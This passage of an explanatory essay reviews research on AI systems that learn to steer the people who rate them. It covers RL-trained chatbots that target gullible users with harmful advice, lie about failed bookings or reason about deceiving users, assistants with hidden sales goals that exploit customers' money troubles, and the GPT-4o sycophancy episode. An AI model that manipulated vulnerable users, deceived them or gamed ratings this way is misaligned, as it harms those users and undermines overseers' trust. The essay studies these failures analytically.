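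An example with invented numbers shows how targeting can raise ratings. Suppose an encouraging reply gets a rating of 9 from gameable users and 2 from everyone else, while sensible advice gets 5 from everyone. If 2% of users are gameable and the chatbot can't tell who they are, encouraging everyone gets an average of 2.14, which is worse than giving everyone sensible advice. If it can tell, it can encourage only the gameable users and give the rest sensible advice, for an average of 5.08. That is barely above 5, but the training selects the best-rated conversations, which will include the few rated 9.

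The chatbot might have targeted these users because their descriptions made them sound gullible. To check, the researchers ran a version in which half of the users were gameable and the two groups' descriptions differed only in favourite colour. The chatbot learned to encourage users who liked red and not those who liked blue, and it learned this faster than with the original descriptions. The researchers suggest that explicitly describing a user as gullible may make a chatbot more careful.

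The colour experiment shows that training linked the harmful replies to whatever predicted a good rating, but not that the finished chatbot forecast anyone's reaction. A rule such as "encourage people who like red" would be enough to produce the replies, and the chatbot might keep following it even if ratings no longer depended on what it said. The users who preferred blue are a useful control, because the same chatbot got low ratings for encouraging them and learned not to.

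In another version, the two groups began with identical messages and descriptions, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from how they responded during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. Ordinary users can therefore also receive harmful advice when a chatbot is unsure who is susceptible.

The researchers also had a trained chatbot write private reasoning before it replied to two copies of the same user, one with gameable traits and one without. With the gameable copy, it almost always justified its harmful advice as for the user's own good, and often showed willingness to deceive the user for that purpose. Williams and colleagues note that this would be evidence of intention if the written reasoning reflected how the model chose its reply, but earlier work shows that it may not.

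### What the remedies did

One remedy was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. In the therapy setting, this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. A chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same on these tests as it had before training, because the tests did not contain the cues that triggered its harmful replies.

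The other remedy used a second language model to filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. In the therapy and political settings, it learned clearly harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

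These results suggest that the remedies changed which methods could earn a good rating but did not remove the steering term, so training still rewarded the chatbot for influencing the person who gave the rating. Limiting the chatbot to immediate rewards would not have removed the term either, because the conversations were so short. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour.

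### How much simulated users can show

One objection is that the researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into the experiment. They instructed a language model to give high ratings to someone who supported a bad decision, and the chatbot learned to support bad decisions. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that some features were unrealistic. The booking tools always failed, and simulated users who took up a harmful habit reliably became happier with the chatbot.

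They reply that a small minority of such users is enough, and that real people do sometimes reward flattery, prefer short-term comfort or fail to notice a mistake. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which language models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. They add that repeatedly training a chatbot on vulnerable people would be costly and perhaps unethical.

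The reply supports the limited conclusion that this kind of training can find and exploit susceptible users if they exist and reveal their susceptibility. The experiment can't show how many such users there are or how clearly a real conversation would reveal them. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites a growing body of work suggesting that simulated users are promising for training language models. But a simulation could match the average user well and still misrepresent the few susceptible users, whose reactions matter most here.

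### Later results with other models

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted the therapy, risky-choice and political settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than it treated the rest.

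Selective targeting appeared again, but its relation to model size depended on the setting. Larger models targeted gameable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and targeting), but more when giving advice about risky choices (+0.81) and answering political questions (+0.72).

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the risky-choice setting step by step to resemble the therapy one. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation between model size and targeting. When they also described users' vulnerability openly and made both groups write in the same style, the correlation came close to the one in the therapy setting. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting a user's desire for approval.

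The protection in the therapy setting came from safety training, not size alone. Two 7-billion-parameter models without that training targeted gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models. Testing the models before training would not have identified the risky ones, because three models of different sizes from the same family all started with no difference between the groups and then diverged widely during training.

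The training method may also matter. Williams and colleagues kept the best and worst of 160 different conversations, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data by earning an unusually high rating. Eshuijs and colleagues instead compared five replies to the same message, so a model could learn only from behaviour it already produced fairly often. They suggest this makes the effects of safety training more likely to last.

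They checked their measure of harm against three human annotators' ratings of 150 replies. It agreed with the annotators almost as well as they agreed with one another. The simulated users' ratings were less well supported, since a second language model often gave different ones. A chatbot could also raise its rating through good behaviour, such as asking the user questions in either advice setting.

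### Hidden goals without further training

A language model can target vulnerable people even if nobody has trained it on their reactions. Jiang and colleagues had 15 models act as a company's chat assistant for a customer choosing between two options. They first recorded which option each model recommended, then told it to promote the other one. In one case, an airline customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no sales goal. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it.

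The researchers paired each customer who mentioned a difficulty with one who said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. They compared how much the sales goal increased the assistant's use of these remarks to push the option. Across nine open models, the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for their counterparts, and 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. The increase was slightly smaller for customers who said they knew little about the subject than for those who said they knew a lot. In all, 12 of the 15 models exploited distress or lack of money.

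Newer models were not consistently better or worse. The newest Gemini model in the study showed increases of about 20 points for both difficulties. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol almost never promoted the company's option, and GPT-5.4 mini exploited customers who were short of money less than it exploited their counterparts.

Comparing the matched customers shows that the assistants' replies depended on the disclosed difficulty. But the customers were scripted and never made a choice, so the study doesn't measure whether the replies would have worked. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues with human participants. When advisers based on GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had a hidden objective, participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold. The participants still rated these advisers as helpful.

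Jiang and colleagues also trained classifiers to examine the conversations as an outside auditor might. From the reply alone, the classifiers could tell with 79% accuracy whether a sales push exploited the customer's difficulty. Classifiers could also usually tell whether a push came from a company's instruction or from the model's own tendencies, scoring above 93% on a measure where 50% is chance. But when the company told the assistant to hide its goal, classifiers trained only on openly stated goals scored between 53% and 61%. Two human annotators were right on 56% and 66% of a sample of 50.

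Adding examples of hidden goals and other kinds of instruction to the training data raised the classifiers' score to 84% on models they had not seen. The improvement depended on training with ways of hiding a goal similar to those in the test, which an auditor may not know in advance. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require companies to register their assistants' commercial goals, so auditors would not have to infer them from conversations.

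## What deployed systems show

Outside the laboratory, auditors can seldom retrain a system or read its instructions, but they can sometimes measure how much it changes what people do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define performative power, the extent to which a firm can steer people, as the most it could change its users' behaviour, on average, by changing its algorithm:

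P = the largest value, over algorithms f, of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what the same user would do if the firm switched to algorithm f, and dist measures the distance between the two. The investigator decides which users, behaviour and algorithms to consider. On a video site, the investigator might study how much time viewers spend on radical content, or what kind of video creators make.

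The petrol website's power over shortages is 40 percentage points, the difference between the 20% chance of dry pumps after a forecast of 0% and the 60% chance after a forecast of 100%. The figure would be the same whether the system chose 0% to keep drivers calm or an engineer typed it in by mistake. Hardt and colleagues point out that an investigator can measure performative power without knowing the firm's objective, how the firm pursues it or whether it succeeds. This suits a competition regulator, but it means performative power measures the capacity to influence people, not the aim of doing so.

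Measuring performative power does give some information about a firm's incentives. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can gain little by steering users, provided small changes in users' behaviour cause only small changes in the firm's loss. In their model of competition, two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have no power, while a monopoly that tailors its decisions to each user has the most. A low measurement is therefore somewhat reassuring, but a high one does not show whether the firm uses its power.

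### Moving a search result

The effect of any one change to an algorithm gives a lower bound on performative power. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, obtained such a bound for Google without the company's help. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged the page of search results before the user saw it. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone or made one of six changes, such as swapping the first two results or hiding the adverts. Making the change took about 40 milliseconds, and users gave no sign of noticing in early feedback.

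The extension ran on the computers of 85 people during their ordinary searches from September 2023 to January 2024. The researchers discarded each person's first four days, in case knowing about the study had affected how they searched, and analysed 45,625 clicks, almost all on Google. Google's top result got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it to second. Moving it to third lowered its share by 27 percentage points, so Google's performative power over clicks on the top result was at least 0.27 for these searches.

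The experiment is relevant to a 2017 competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison sites and displaying its own service in prominent boxes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that on searches with a shopping box, the box, adverts and a drop of one place together reduced the top result's clicks by 66%. Only 3.2% of the recorded events involved such a box. As an illustration, they suppose that a rival site gets 80% of its visitors through Google, and 70% of those while it ranks first or second. Google could then redirect about 30% of the site's traffic.

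Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. The clicks a ranking produces can therefore seem to confirm it, much as the outcomes a performatively stable model produces seem to confirm the model. Google's order still appeared to reflect relevance better than the alternatives, since its top result drew more clicks when shown first than its replacements did.

The researchers had approached the participants personally, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone. The Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place drop in Britain, which makes the size of the effect more credible. But the extension chose the arrangements at random, so the clicks would have moved just as far whether Google ranked purely by relevance or purely to favour its own shops.

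### Election forecasts and turnout

Many election forecasters publish a probability, as the newspaper does for the bank. On the night of the 2018 US midterm elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight ran a live model that misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) report in *Projecting Confidence* that Republican odds on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50%, and that yields on US government bonds jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. If the error moved the markets, the forecast influenced traders even though nobody had chosen it to induce that response. However, traders could also see the partial counts, so some may have independently misread them in the same way.

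Westwood and colleagues, who mainly wanted to know whether forecasts keep voters at home, showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an imaginary Senate race, expressed as a share of the vote, a chance of winning or both. People who read that their preferred candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5%, while those who read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning, which described the same polling, expected 64.6%.

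In each of five rounds of a second experiment, 1,171 people joined one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote for their team. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a forecast that the researchers had set at random. Compared with a forecast of even odds, one giving a team a 70% chance of winning reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, and one giving it a 90% chance reduced voting by 6.9. Changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect.

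The random assignment makes this good evidence that forecasts can affect a decision to vote, at least in a game with small stakes. Its relevance to real elections is disputed, and the statistician Andrew Gelman reviews the argument in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). Nate Silver, FiveThirtyEight's founder, objected that people in the survey were underconfident, not overconfident. The responses partly support him, because those who read "87%" put the chance of victory at only about 70% on average, but they also expected a landslide. The survey can't show which of these beliefs would matter more on election day.

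Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen also found that probabilities make a lead look larger, but they found no significant effect on intentions to vote across four studies with 854 people. Westwood's team replied that 93% of people in its own survey said they would vote, which left little room for a forecast to change the answer, whereas real voting takes time. Urminsky added that the misperception is small in close races and larger in lopsided ones, where many more people would have to stay at home to change the result. Gelman doubted that such a small influence would have a large effect, but thought a small effect might be enough to change a close election, and concluded that he didn't know.

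Evidence from real elections is mixed on whether forecasts raise or lower participation. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. Exit polls are more conclusive than forecasts, so this may be close to an upper limit on how much a forecast could lower turnout. Yang, Cai and colleagues, in *Swaying the Public*, built a working forecast of the 2022 races for US governor and showed it to 1,327 people in 15 states. It slightly increased their intention to take part, but the study did not measure whether they voted.

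Gelman argues that forecasters have an incentive to let their numbers jump around, because every jump is news. A forecaster who acted on that incentive would be trying to make readers pay attention, and any effect on turnout would be a side effect. Even a firm estimate of the effect on turnout would therefore not show what forecasters want.

Prediction markets raise the same question with money at stake. Lee (2026), in *New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters*, reports a survey in which market odds changed voters' views of which candidates were electable, though the finding concerns opinions, not votes. The odds also come from many traders, who may have different reasons for moving them. Lang and Price (2026), in *Inside the booming market for US midterm election bets*, report that betting surged before the 2026 midterms and that traders could bet on when candidates might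 drop out. A trader with influence over a candidate could profit from such a bet as Hudson's bribing forecaster does.

### Medical scores that make themselves accurate

Doctors sometimes use a risk score to decide whom to treat, and the treatment then affects whether the predicted outcome occurs. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that wants to spare dying cancer patients unnecessary radiotherapy. The hospital fits a model to old records, finds that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, and gives radiotherapy only to those with slow-growing ones. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from patients who would have benefited.

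A hypothetical example shows why the hospital might not notice. Suppose half the patients have each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours but leaves it at 60% for slow-growing ones. Overall survival was 50% when everyone was treated and falls to 40% under the new policy. A common measure of a score's quality is the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. The policy widens the survival gap between the groups, which raises that chance from 60% to 71%, so the hospital's monitoring would record an improvement.

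A helpful score can look worse after deployment for the same reason. If doctors give an effective drug to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those people have heart attacks, and the score discriminates less well. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that a score which is well calibrated both before and after doctors use it did not change outcomes, so it was not useful for deciding on treatment. A hospital that judged its scores by accuracy alone could keep a harmful score and withdraw one that saved lives.

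These results come from proofs and simulations, not from patients harmed by a particular score, but the conditions for such harm exist in practice. For example, doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook. Nobody in the example intended the deaths that resulted, since the model was trained only on old records and the hospital wanted to spare its patients from over-treatment.

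### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

As far as the evidence shows, none of the systems described so far learned from the responses of the people it affected. A chatbot does when its developer trains it on users' ratings, and OpenAI has described one case in which this went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

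OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks they probably amplified the shift toward flattery.

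The tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch a model did not include one specifically for flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company launched it because of their response.

Training gave the model an incentive to win approval, and the model's behaviour moved in the direction the incentive favoured. This suggests that the model learned to act on the incentive, but the evidence is incomplete because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison with a version trained without the ratings.

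The record better supports the view that GPT-4o agreed with users out of habit than that it was pursuing their approval. Training that makes highly rated responses more common can produce a model that agrees with everyone, without the model predicting how a given user will react. The tendency may even predate the update, since OpenAI says its main reward signal had been holding it in check. But OpenAI reports no test in which the model's responses couldn't reach the user, so its account doesn't rule out that the model was pursuing approval.

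Two other details fit either explanation. The revised instructions reduced much of the harm before the rollback, but an instruction can override a habit as well as a goal. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A model that pursued approval could use such memories to tailor its replies, but so could a model that had only learned a habit of responding to cues, like the one Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned for users who preferred red.

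The decision to launch is the clearest example in the record of a choice somebody made because of users' reactions. In Hardt and colleagues' terms, choosing a model by testing it on live users rewards steering as well as learning. The company didn't want flattery, which its published guidelines discourage, but its selection procedure could still favour it.

OpenAI said in its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This might discourage flattery that users later regret. It could also reward a model for changing what satisfies them, as happened when Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders over a longer horizon. The result would depend on how OpenAI measures satisfaction and on whether training rewards earlier replies for later satisfaction.

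### What an outside observer cannot see

To tell inducement from its alternatives, an observer would want to know what training rewarded, what the system would have produced if it could not have influenced the response, and what people would have done without the system. Outsiders rarely know all three. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues could measure how people clicked when search results were arranged differently, but Google's ranking method is private. A hospital may know exactly how its score was fitted and can recalculate it for any patient, but once it uses the score to decide whom to treat, it can no longer observe how the patients it turned away would have fared with treatment.

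OpenAI was much better placed because it knew its reward signals, could run the model in conversations that no user would read, and had users on both versions during its trial. Its published account describes the signals but not their weights, and says that users liked the update but not whether they acted differently because of it. An outsider can't tell from this how far GPT-4o influenced anyone, let alone why it wrote what it did.

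Better access to usage data would help measure influence, especially if the company had assigned versions at random, but testing for inducement would still require an experiment on the model itself.
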